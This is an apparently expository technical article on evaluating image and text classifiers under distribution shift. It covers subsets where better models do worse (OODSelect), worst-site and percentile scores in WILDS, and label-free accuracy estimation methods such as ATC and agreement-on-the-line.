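| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | All six | Images 5 and 6 |
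|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

With accuracies expressed as plain percentages, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on all six images is 0.95. On images 5 and 6 alone, it is −0.94, the lowest for any pair of images.

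With six images, someone could check all 15 pairs by hand, but 71,433 X-rays have far too many subsets to check. OODSelect therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together. Model i's accuracy on the selection is

aᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ,

where Zᵢⱼ is the entry in the table. The search looks for weights that minimise

corr(Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy), Φ⁻¹(a)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

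The first term is the correlation across models on the probit scale. The method first moves accuracies of 0 or 1 slightly inwards, because their probits are infinite. The second term is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the selection size close to a chosen number S. Without it, the search could select only a handful of examples.

Each weight is the output of a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The correlation then changes smoothly with the weights, so a computer can lower it in small steps, as in training a neural network. The weights should end up close to 0 or 1, though the method may miss the best subset.

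Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. They used 60% of the models to search for a subset, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and 20% to calculate the correlations they report. If a subset's correlation was negative only because of quirks in the first group of models, it should not be negative in the last group.

### What the search found

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversed trend. The table gives the largest subset that met this standard in each test:

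| Test data | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments, toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
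| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (one wildlife camera location) | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

(For the X-rays, a plot in the paper gives 0.86 and −0.60, the figures used earlier, instead of 0.85 and −0.46. The standard error of the −0.46 is 0.14.)

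Smaller subsets often had much stronger reversals. On 40,000 of the X-rays (56%), the correlation was −0.97. The largest reversed subset of the online comments could be considerably bigger than the 25,000 in the table, because the next size tested was 50,000, where the correlation was 0.98.

The X-rays come from a single institution, the wildlife photographs from one camera location, and each set of tissue patches from one hospital. At each of these four sites, the trend over all the examples was positive. OODSelect therefore found reversed trends only in subgroups within sites, and scoring each site separately would not have revealed them. Salaudeen and colleagues did not test iWildCam or FMoW, the two datasets with the most useful divisions into cameras and regions.

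### How well the reversals survive the checks

Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extremely good or bad models cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using it does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but for PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation on the largest "reversed" subset is positive. Hospital 5 has a smaller subset of 15,000 patches (10%) with a rank correlation of −0.71, but in PACS the rank correlation is positive for every subset of 50 or more sketches. On the 1,000 wildlife photographs with a correlation of −0.77, the rank correlation is only −0.22, so a minority of the models probably accounts for much of that result.

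The reversals might also depend on similar networks appearing in both the search and the final test. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues kept whole families of networks out of the search and tested the subsets only on those families. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held, and the reversal was again clearest on the X-rays. This is good evidence that different kinds of network fail on many of the same images.

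The researchers also compared OODSelect with selecting the examples that models most often got wrong. The 1,000 hardest X-rays had a correlation of zero, presumably because every model failed on all of them, leaving no differences to correlate. The 7,500 hardest X-rays had a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose, so OODSelect did more than collect difficult X-rays. At hospital 5, however, the two methods gave similar results, with correlations of −0.44 for the 5,000 hardest patches and −0.43 for OODSelect's 5,000.

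Salaudeen and colleagues take the weak correlations on hard examples as a sign that OODSelect does not simply pick up wrong labels. This is not convincing for tasks with two possible answers, because better models score lower on mislabeled examples, which is the pattern OODSelect searches for. If a model reads 80% of the mislabeled X-rays correctly, it will score 20% on them, and one that reads 90% correctly will score 10%. A hand check like the one by Zhong and colleagues would help show how many of the selected X-rays are mislabeled.

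It would also be useful to run OODSelect on ID test data, a comparison Salaudeen and colleagues do not report. If it found equally large reversed subsets there, the reversals would have little to do with moving to a new place. Kaplun and colleagues found non-monotone images in CIFAR-10's own test set, and Zhong and colleagues also found declines in ID data.

### Why a large subset can contain few declining examples

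A negative correlation on 77% of the X-rays does not mean that better models do worse on each of them. In the invented table, the best subset of three consists of images 5 and 6 plus either image 3 or image 4. Its correlation is −0.89, although it includes an image that only the best model gets right.

Examples that all models answer the same way can enlarge a subset even more. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and better models are less accurate on 100 of them, more accurate on 200, and no different on the remaining 700, where every model gets the same result. Adding the 700 to the 100 changes every model's number of correct answers by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same when accuracy is measured in plain percentages. The search could then report a reversed trend on 80% of the images even though accuracy declines on only 10%.

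The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. If accuracy on the 100 images fell from 60% to 40% between the weakest and the strongest model, accuracy on the 800 would fall by only 2.5 points. Slopes would show the size of the loss, but the paper's table of results gives only correlations. One could also count the examples with falling accuracy directly from the table of correct and wrong answers that OODSelect uses. That count would be easier to interpret than the size of the largest reversed subset.

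Public descriptions of the work have overstated these results. Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range matches the sizes of the largest subsets with a reversed trend. But at a correlation of −0.3, ID accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variance in accuracy on the subset, so the best model could easily be above average on it. The statement is more accurate for the 40,000 X-rays with a correlation of −0.97.

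### Whether the subsets are recognisable groups

OODSelect chooses examples by their outcomes, so the chosen examples need not have anything else in common. Holding some models out of the search shows whether new models fail on the same images, but not whether any model will fail on new images, because the search uses every image in the test set. A stricter test would be to run the search on half of the images, describe what the selected ones share, and use that description to pick images from the other half. If better models also did worse on those images, the description would be useful for future patients or photographs.

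Salaudeen and colleagues offer some evidence that the selected examples share features. Searches for subsets of different sizes selected many of the same examples, more than random selection would. This shows that the search is stable, but it would also be stable if it were picking out unrelated mislabelled images. The selected photographs from the wildlife camera included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. This is consistent with models relying on daylight as a shortcut.

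According to the clinical records that come with the X-rays, "Pleural Other", a category of problems with the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. Because the subset is so large, these figures imply a rate of about 38% among the X-rays left out. Patients' sex and race and the presence of medical devices also showed statistically significant differences.

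The paper also says that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. The higher pleural rate in the subset does not establish this, because accuracy could fall on the pleural patients the search selected and rise on the others. A better test would be to plot each model's accuracy on all patients with a pleural condition, including those the search did not select, against its ID accuracy.

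For datasets without such records, the researchers tried to describe the subsets automatically. One model captioned the images, a second proposed differences between the selected images and the ID ones, and a third scored how well each proposal fitted. The results included "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches in PACS and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the method was not reliable and that people may be unable to perceive some features that models use.

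No hospital treats only the patients that such a search selects. For a hospital that treats the full range of patients, the positive overall trend still favours the model with the highest ID accuracy. One could therefore argue, as Salaudeen and colleagues discuss, that a correlation is not really spurious if it keeps helping on average. They reply that it still harms the people for whom it fails, and that an average can hide this harm. Their reply is strongest when staff can recognise the affected patients in advance, because they could then use another model or ask a specialist. The harm also matters if another hospital has many more such patients, because the model with the highest ID accuracy could be the wrong choice there.

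### Models that were not trained on the same data

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can classify images without training on a particular dataset. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the selected subsets, the reversals disappeared. The correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for the wildlife photographs, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

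They warn against reading this as evidence that vision-language models are robust to shortcuts. If these models have seen neither the ID data nor the selected images, both are OOD for them, and the comparison doesn't measure what happens when a model moves from familiar to unfamiliar data. If their training included these public datasets, both are familiar. In either case, there is no reason to expect them to share the shortcuts that other models learned from a particular training set. Vision-language models may have different shortcuts, which fail on different images.

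The positive correlations are some evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause of the reversals, because better vision-language models should also disagree with wrong labels. This evidence is limited, because images that every ordinary model gets right may still separate good vision-language models from bad ones, and enough of these images could make the correlation positive despite the mislabelled ones.

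A subset where better models do worse is specific to the training set and the collection of models used to find it, so an organisation that switches to a different kind of model would need a new search. Few hospitals could train the hundreds of models a search requires. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets, but only for the datasets they tested.

### Testing a known shortcut directly

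When researchers already suspect a shortcut, they can define the test groups by the shortcut instead of by the models' errors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this for a text-classification task in which an "actor cue" can be absent, agree with the correct label or contradict it. The comparison is between ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation, a method intended to discourage shortcuts:

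| Test condition | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Mean, with equal weight for each condition | 73.4% | 70.4% |

Ordinary training scores three points higher on average but almost ten points lower when the cue is misleading. These examples were not chosen for being ones that models got wrong, so selection cannot explain the gap. Researchers could also score hundreds of models on the same test sets to measure a trend. This approach would not find a shortcut that nobody suspects, so researchers could first use a search like OODSelect to find a possible cue, then test models on new examples with and without it to confirm its effect.

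## Worst-site, percentile and averaged scores

The choice between two models can depend on how the results from each site are combined, because each method measures something different. Suppose three sites supply 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 test images. Model A gets 92%, 70% and 60% of them right, and model B gets 86%, 80% and 76%. In the table, Aₛ is the accuracy at site s, wₛ is the site's share of the images, and k is the number of sites.

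| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | Σ wₛAₛ | How many images will the model get right if the mix of sites stays the same? | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| Macro-average over sites | Σ Aₛ / k | What accuracy can a randomly chosen site expect? | 74.0% | 80.7% |
| Worst-site accuracy | min Aₛ | How bad is the worst site in the test? | 60% | 76% |
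| 10th percentile of sites | Lowest value that at least 10% of sites are at or below | What accuracy do about nine sites in ten reach? | 60% | 76% |
| Mean of the worst two thirds | Mean of the lowest 2k/3 accuracies | How accurate is the model at the bad sites, on average? | 65% | 78% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | √(Σ(Aₛ − mean)² / (k − 1)) | How much does accuracy depend on the site? | 16.4 points | 5.0 points |

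Model A has the higher pooled accuracy, but model B scores better on every other measure. A makes 1,340 errors in total and B makes 1,560, but A makes 260 more than B at the two small sites. If the two small sites stay equal in size, A has the higher pooled accuracy only when the large site supplies more than 68% of the images. A company that processes all the images centrally, in these proportions, might reasonably prefer A, but the staff at the small sites would prefer B.

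With three sites, the 10th percentile is the worst site, so the percentile adds information only when there are many more sites. The mean of the worst fraction of sites is also called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a term from finance, where the fraction is usually 5% or 10%. The spread is useful only alongside a measure of how accurate the model is, because a model with 50% accuracy at every site has a spread of zero.

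### Averaging over classes is different

A macro-average can also give equal weight to classes, as iWildCam's macro F1 does with species, and the result can be very different from an average over cameras. Suppose two cameras take 100 photographs each. Deer appear in 95 photographs from the first camera and 99 from the second, and the rest show foxes. A model that labels every photograph "deer" has a macro-average accuracy of 97% over cameras and 50% over species.

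An average over species can hide a model's failure at one camera. If the model misidentifies all 200 deer there but recognises the 9,800 deer at other cameras, its accuracy on deer is still 98%, so the average barely falls.

### The scores that WILDS uses

Koh and colleagues chose a main score for each of the ten WILDS datasets to suit its intended use:

| Dataset and task | Main score | Reason |
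|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species | Macro F1 over species | Endangered species are rare, and pooled accuracy mostly reflects common ones |
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue | Pooled accuracy | Half of the patches contain tumour, so accuracy is a reasonable measure |
| RxRx1: genetic treatments given to cells | Pooled accuracy | The rarest cell type has too few training images for a worst-type score |
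| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of molecules | Average precision, with equal weight for each of 128 laboratory tests | Only 1.4% of results are positive |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photographs of fields | Macro-average over photography sessions | Sessions differ greatly in their number of images |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Worst accuracy among 16 subgroups | Models may wrongly link mentions of some identities with toxicity |
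| FMoW: building and land use | Worst-region accuracy | The model should also work well in regions with little data |
| PovertyMap: wealth of African villages | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Predicting wealth within each type of area is harder |
| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | 10th percentile of reviewers | The model should work consistently across users |
| Py150: code completion | Accuracy on class and method names | Programmers mainly use code completion for these |

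Only GlobalWheat, FMoW and Amazon have main scores based on separate results for each site, if each Amazon reviewer counts as a site. The main scores for CivilComments and PovertyMap are based on subgroups. The other five scores could stay high even if a model failed at a small site.

A pooled score can be misleading even when there are only two groups. On PovertyMap, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in countries not used for training was 0.78 overall, but 0.46 in rural areas and 0.59 in urban ones. The overall correlation is higher than both because urban areas are generally richer, so a model can raise it by distinguishing urban from rural areas.

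For Amazon, Koh and colleagues reported the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, following researchers who train models across many users' devices and commonly report percentiles of users. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, and the 10th percentile was 53.8%. Chance explains part of this spread, because each of the 1,334 reviewers supplied only 75 test reviews. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Real differences between reviewers explain more of the spread. Assuming roughly normal distributions, removing the noise would raise the 10th percentile only to about 55%.

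The GlobalWheat results make it possible to compare the scores on real sites. Koh and colleagues trained a model on European fields and reported its accuracy for 21 sessions in North America and Australia, each at one place and time with one sensor. These results give the following scores:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean over all 720 images | 47.9% |
| Macro-average over sessions (the official score) | 49.6% |
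| 10th percentile of sessions | 29.0% |
| Mean of the worst third of sessions | 31.2% |
| Worst session | 16.0% |
| Standard deviation between sessions | 16.8 points |

The two averages are nearly equal, and neither shows that accuracy is 77% at one Canadian site and below 18% in both sessions at a site in Arizona. A macro-average gives small sites the same weight as large ones, but high accuracy at some sites can still hide failures at others.

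The macro-average also gives very small sites the same weight as large ones. The two smallest sessions have 15 images between them, or 2% of the total, but make up almost 10% of the macro-average. Most of those images contain no wheat heads, so the model scores either 0% or 100% on each. In the session with eight images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across training runs, enough to move the macro-average by 0.7 points.

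Koh and colleagues decided against a worst-session score because some sessions are harder than others. They also trained a model partly on images from the test sessions, which shows how much room there was for improvement. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 41.8% at one Australian session and from 48.9% to 73.3% at one in Kansas. A worst-session score would direct attention to the Australian session, even though better training data would improve accuracy more at the Kansas one.

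### What a percentile says about future sites

A percentile can be a statement about sites that nobody has tested yet. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that developers should aim for models that do well at most sites, because a good average allows many failures and preparing for the worst possible site makes models too cautious. They measure *risk*, the model's average loss at a site, where the loss is larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The α-quantile of risk is the smallest t for which

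Pr(risk at a randomly drawn site ≤ t) ≥ α.

Setting α to 0.5 gives the median site, and 1 gives the worst. A value of 0.9 corresponds to the 10th percentile of accuracy, because higher risk means lower accuracy.

Suppose a developer tests a model at 100 randomly chosen American hospitals and finds that it is at least 80% accurate at 90 of them. If the developer then deploys it at every American hospital, it should reach 80% at about 90% of them. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation requires the tested and future sites to be independent draws from the same population, which is rarely true. For example, hospitals share suppliers and funders, and new ones open. The hospitals that volunteer for a study may also be better equipped than the rest.

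A percentile estimated from few sites is very uncertain, even if the sites were sampled at random. With 48 cameras, a 95% confidence interval for the 10th percentile of accuracy among all cameras runs roughly from the lowest accuracy in the test to the tenth lowest. If accuracy across cameras is normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval typically runs from about 58% to 72%. Adding cameras would narrow it, while adding photographs from each camera would have little effect.

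The worst-site score has a different problem because its meaning changes with the number of sites tested. If sites are independent draws, a new site has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being worse than all k tested ones, which is 17% for five sites and 2% for 48. With the same normal distribution, the expected worst accuracy is 68% among five sites, 58% among 48 and 50% among 500. Sampling noise pushes the observed minimum even lower. A developer who tests more sites will therefore tend to report a worse score for the same model.

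Eastwood and colleagues compared several training methods by their risk at the 48 iWildCam test cameras. CORAL is a method that encourages a network to represent images from different cameras in statistically similar ways. Lower numbers are better:

| Training method | Mean | Median | 0.9 quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
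| Invariant risk minimisation | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Among the first four methods, invariant risk minimisation performs best at the 0.9 quantile but has the poorest result on the worst camera. Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst training cameras, did not improve performance on the worst test camera.

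Eastwood and colleagues developed the last two methods, which minimise an estimated quantile of risk over the training cameras. These methods had the lowest risk at the high quantiles, as intended, and also the lowest mean risk. The second result is surprising because standard training minimises average loss. The researchers suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to be representative, or that WILDS test sites are harder than the training sites. The first explanation is more plausible for iWildCam, because Koh and colleagues assigned its cameras to training and testing at random.

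### How often the order changes

In WILDS, the ranking of methods changes most clearly on CivilComments when they are scored by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy. Of seven training methods, standard training had the highest average accuracy (92.2%) and by far the lowest worst-group accuracy (56.0%). Compared with standard training, a version of Group DRO was about two points less accurate on average and 14 points more accurate in the worst group.

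Other changes in ranking in WILDS are less convincing. On FMoW, CORAL came last of four methods on average accuracy and second on worst-region accuracy, but the worst-region gaps between methods adjacent in the ranking were no larger than the usual variation between training runs. On Amazon, Group DRO came last on average and second at the 10th percentile, but the best and worst methods at that percentile differed by only 1.4 points. That is about one review, since each reviewer has 75 reviews and each review accounts for 1.3 points of their accuracy.

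The choice of score also affects which version of a model developers keep. Irie and colleagues trained FMoW models with four settings and selected a version from each run by either overall accuracy or worst-region accuracy on validation images. Selecting by worst-region accuracy raised it by 1.1 to 2.9 points on validation images, but by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on test images. Overall test accuracy fell by up to 1.3 points. Some of the validation gain was probably luck, since a version can be selected because it happened to do well on one region's validation images.

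Recent studies of other tasks have found that most models keep their rank when the averaging method changes. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases. Giving equal weight to each of four urgency levels, instead of to each case, reversed the order of about 9% of pairs of models, and no model moved more than three places. Leaving out one source of cases had a larger effect, reversing about 12% of pairs and moving one model from third to eighth. The first and last places never changed. *CreativityPrism* (2025), which ranks language models on creative tasks, compared four ways of averaging and found rank correlations of at least 0.92, with the same top eight models each time.

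Model rankings are less stable when a score depends heavily on a few bad results. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) ranked image models over several variants of ImageNet. The top model changed when the researchers replaced a weighted average with a geometric mean, in which an improvement from 2% to 4% on one dataset counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. The new top model ranked first because of its result on a single dataset, on which every model did poorly.

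A harmonic mean is even more sensitive to low scores. The harmonic mean of 90% and 10% is 18%. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a benchmark that averages 498 programming tasks this way. It found that each agent's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, which makes the average close to a worst-case score in practice.

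A true worst-case score can depend on even less data. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) includes each model's lowest accuracy in any class as one of its measures, and one class had only two examples. Nearly all of the difference between models on this measure came from whether they got either example right. When the researchers dropped this measure and another on which the models barely differed, disagreement between rankings fell by about a third. Some reported changes in ranking are therefore noise, not a real conflict between average and worst-case performance.

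These recent studies mostly vary the weights of tasks, classes or datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about cameras or hospitals. Even when a ranking is stable, the top model may not be the best one for a particular user. In *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, the top model overall is not the top model on tasks for healthcare professionals.

### Why every single score can miss a falling site

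All these scores describe one model at a time. Calculating them for successive models shows whether the score is rising, but not whether accuracy is rising at each site. Here is an invented case with two sites of equal size:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Site Y | 90% | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Mean of the two sites | 70% | 74.5% | 79% | 81% |
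| Worst site | 50% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| Gap between sites | 40 points | 19 points | 2 points | 18 points |

From model 1 to model 3, the mean and the worst-site score both rise and the gap almost closes, but site Y loses 12 points. The worst-site score doesn't fall until model 4 because site X is the worst site for the first two models. A rising worst-site score therefore shows improvement at a particular site only if that site stays the worst, as Africa generally does in FMoW.

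### What to plot instead

For a single model, a more informative plot has one row per site, showing the site's accuracy, a confidence interval that allows for bursts, and the number of images. A vertical line marks pooled accuracy. Small sites stay visible, and their wide intervals show how uncertain their accuracy is. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) has a similar display comparing blood sugar control among diabetic patients at 78 American veterans' hospitals. It gives an interval for each hospital's result and another for its rank, which discourages readers from assuming that the bottom hospital is certainly the worst.

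When there are hundreds of sites, a curve showing the share of sites below each level of accuracy is easier to read than a table. Eastwood and colleagues recommend examining this whole distribution, since it includes the worst site and every percentile, including the median. The curve doesn't identify the sites, so developers should also publish a table that does.

A plot comparing many models needs a line for each site as well as the pooled line, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and both axes on the probit scale. A site line that is parallel to the pooled line but lower shows a difference in level, and one that is flatter or falling shows a difference in trend. Each line also needs an uncertainty band that allows for bursts. Sites with too few images for a useful slope can appear as intervals for one or two chosen models. In the invented case above, site Y's line would already slope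 downwards at model 2, two models before the worst-site score fell.

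## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

Published site results do not help someone whose site is not among them. BioCLIP 2's accuracy varied so much between the StreamTrap cameras that its average is a poor guide to its accuracy at a new camera. A new site soon produces plenty of images, but without labels. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why labels may be unavailable: experts can cost too much, the data can change faster than people can label them, and privacy rules can prevent annotators from seeing them. *Label-free accuracy estimation* tries to predict a model's accuracy from its outputs on the unlabelled images.

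### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier gives each image a probability for every class, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. The simplest estimate of accuracy at the new site is the model's average confidence there. This estimate is correct if the model is well calibrated, but it is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

*Difference of confidences* (DoC) corrects for this with labelled ID images. It measures how far the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy on those images, then subtracts that amount from its average confidence at the new site. This assumes that the model is equally overconfident on both sets of images.

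*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) works in two steps:

1. On labelled ID images, find a threshold such that the share of images with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy.
2. At the new site, count the share of images with confidence above that threshold. This is the estimated accuracy.

Here are ten invented scores from each place:

| | Confidence scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| ID images, 7 of 10 classified correctly | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 | 0.795 |
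| Images from the new site, no labels | 0.98, 0.93, 0.86, 0.79, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.49, 0.41 | 0.702 |

Seven of the ID scores must lie above the threshold, so any value between 0.66 and 0.74 works, such as 0.70. At the new site, five scores are above 0.70, so ATC estimates 50% accuracy. Average confidence gives an estimate of 70%. DoC subtracts the 9.5 points of overconfidence on the ID images and gives 61%. The three estimates differ by up to 20 points, although they use the same scores.

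ATC's estimate is accurate when there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, even if the seven correct answers are not the seven most confident ones. This balance has to hold at the new site too. If a shortcut makes the model confidently wrong there, more errors end up above the threshold and the estimate is too high.

A change in the mix of classes can also bias the accuracy estimate, because models trained on uneven data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore fit a separate correction for each predicted class. Their tool, MOVAL, averages several such estimates and can also estimate other scores, such as sensitivity and F1.

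### Agreement between pairs of models

Another approach compares the answers of several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, the study whose thresholds for strong and weak trends appeared earlier, found that when accuracy is on the line, agreement usually is too. If each dot stands for a pair of networks instead of a single one, and its position shows how often the two give the same answer on ID and OOD images, the dots fall close to a line with almost the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. Agreement needs no labels, so this suggests a method:

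1. For each pair of models, measure agreement on ID images and at the new site.
2. Fit a line through these values on the probit scale.
3. Apply the line to a model's ID accuracy to estimate its accuracy at the new site.

For example, suppose pairs of models with 80% ID agreement agree on 67% of the new site's images, and pairs with 90% ID agreement agree on 81%. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4, so a model with 85% ID accuracy should get about 74% at the new site.

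Using the method to find sites that depart from the trend is circular, because it assumes that accuracy at the site is on the line. Two models with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate. In Camelyon17, models with equal ID accuracy had very different accuracy at the unseen hospital, so a single estimate would have been badly wrong for some of them. If accuracy at a site falls as ID accuracy rises, a rising agreement line will rank the models in reverse order.

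A loose agreement line is a useful warning, and a user can check for it without labels. A tight line is less reassuring, because models that share a shortcut also share its errors. Suppose that 30% of the photographs at a new camera have a misleading background, and that every model gives the same wrong answer on them. On the other 70%, the models perform as they do on ID images. A model with 90% ID accuracy then gets 63% at this camera. Two models that agree on 88% of ID images agree on 92% of the new ones, because they always agree on the photographs with misleading backgrounds. With agreement plotted in plain percentages, the dots for all pairs lie exactly on one line, and that line predicts 93% accuracy for the model that gets 63%.

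### Trained error predictors and outside references

A second model can also predict when the first will be wrong. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, train a text classifier on one site, record which examples it gets wrong, and train an error predictor on that record. When the predictor is a large language model, they show it examples of right and wrong answers instead of training it. At a new site, the estimated accuracy is the share of examples on which the predictor predicts no error. This assumes that the classifier fails on the same kinds of examples at every site.

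Pham and colleagues predict a model's accuracy on a whole dataset at once. They train an evaluator on many examples, each pairing a numerical description of how a dataset differs from a model's training data with the model's known accuracy on that dataset. The examples come from a pool of reference models so that the evaluator can adapt quickly to a new model. For images, they create the shifted datasets by editing photographs, for instance by changing the light or the background. The evaluator can be accurate at a real site only if these edits resemble the ways that site's images differ from the training data.

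Most of these methods rely on the outputs of the model under test, or of models trained on the same data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which adds an outside model, such as CLIP. FRAP rescales the outside model's probabilities to match the tested model's level of confidence, then blends the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model for each image. It scores each of the tested model's predictions by how well it matches the blend, then uses a threshold to convert the scores into an estimated accuracy, much as ATC does.

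This could reveal a shortcut that CLIP does not use. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, the reversed trends they had found disappeared, which is some reason to expect CLIP to make different mistakes. FRAP will still overestimate accuracy wherever both models are wrong in the same way.

### Why no method can work for every shift

Suppose a model labels every impala and every common duiker in infrared photographs "impala". At one camera 90% of these animals are impala, and at another 50% are, so the model's accuracy on them is 90% at the first and 50% at the second. If the two sets of photographs are otherwise indistinguishable, any accuracy estimate based on the photographs and the model's outputs will be the same for both cameras. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 70%, which is 20 points off at each camera. More photographs or a better method would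 not help, because the missing information is in the labels.

The same thing happens when the meaning of a label changes. For example, a sepsis model's scores don't indicate which definition of sepsis a hospital uses.

Every label-free method therefore needs an assumption about how the new site differs. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues acknowledge this and designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. They advise users to make sure that labels mean the same thing at both sites and that the patients are similar. This excludes differences in labeling and patient population, which are two of the main reasons medical models perform differently between hospitals, and a hospital cannot rule out those differences from the images alone.

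### Ranking models on one dataset

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

| Test data | ATC | DoC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
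|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

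The methods work well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies mostly used, and much less well on cameras and hospitals. (The DoC column may be too pessimistic, because Yu and colleagues appear to score the change in confidence by itself, without adding it to ID accuracy.)

Agreement works best where accuracy follows the line most closely. It ranks models well on FMoW, poorly on iWildCam and backwards on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues found almost no trend among pretrained models like the ones used here. The circularity would lead us to expect this. But ATC, which does not use a line, also gets worse in that order, so iWildCam and Camelyon17 may be harder for every method.

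ATC's strong result on FMoW is less useful than it looks. The accuracy trend there is so tight that ranking the models by ID accuracy, which needs no new images, would probably work about as well. The estimates could also all be 20 points too high and still have a high rank correlation with the true accuracies.

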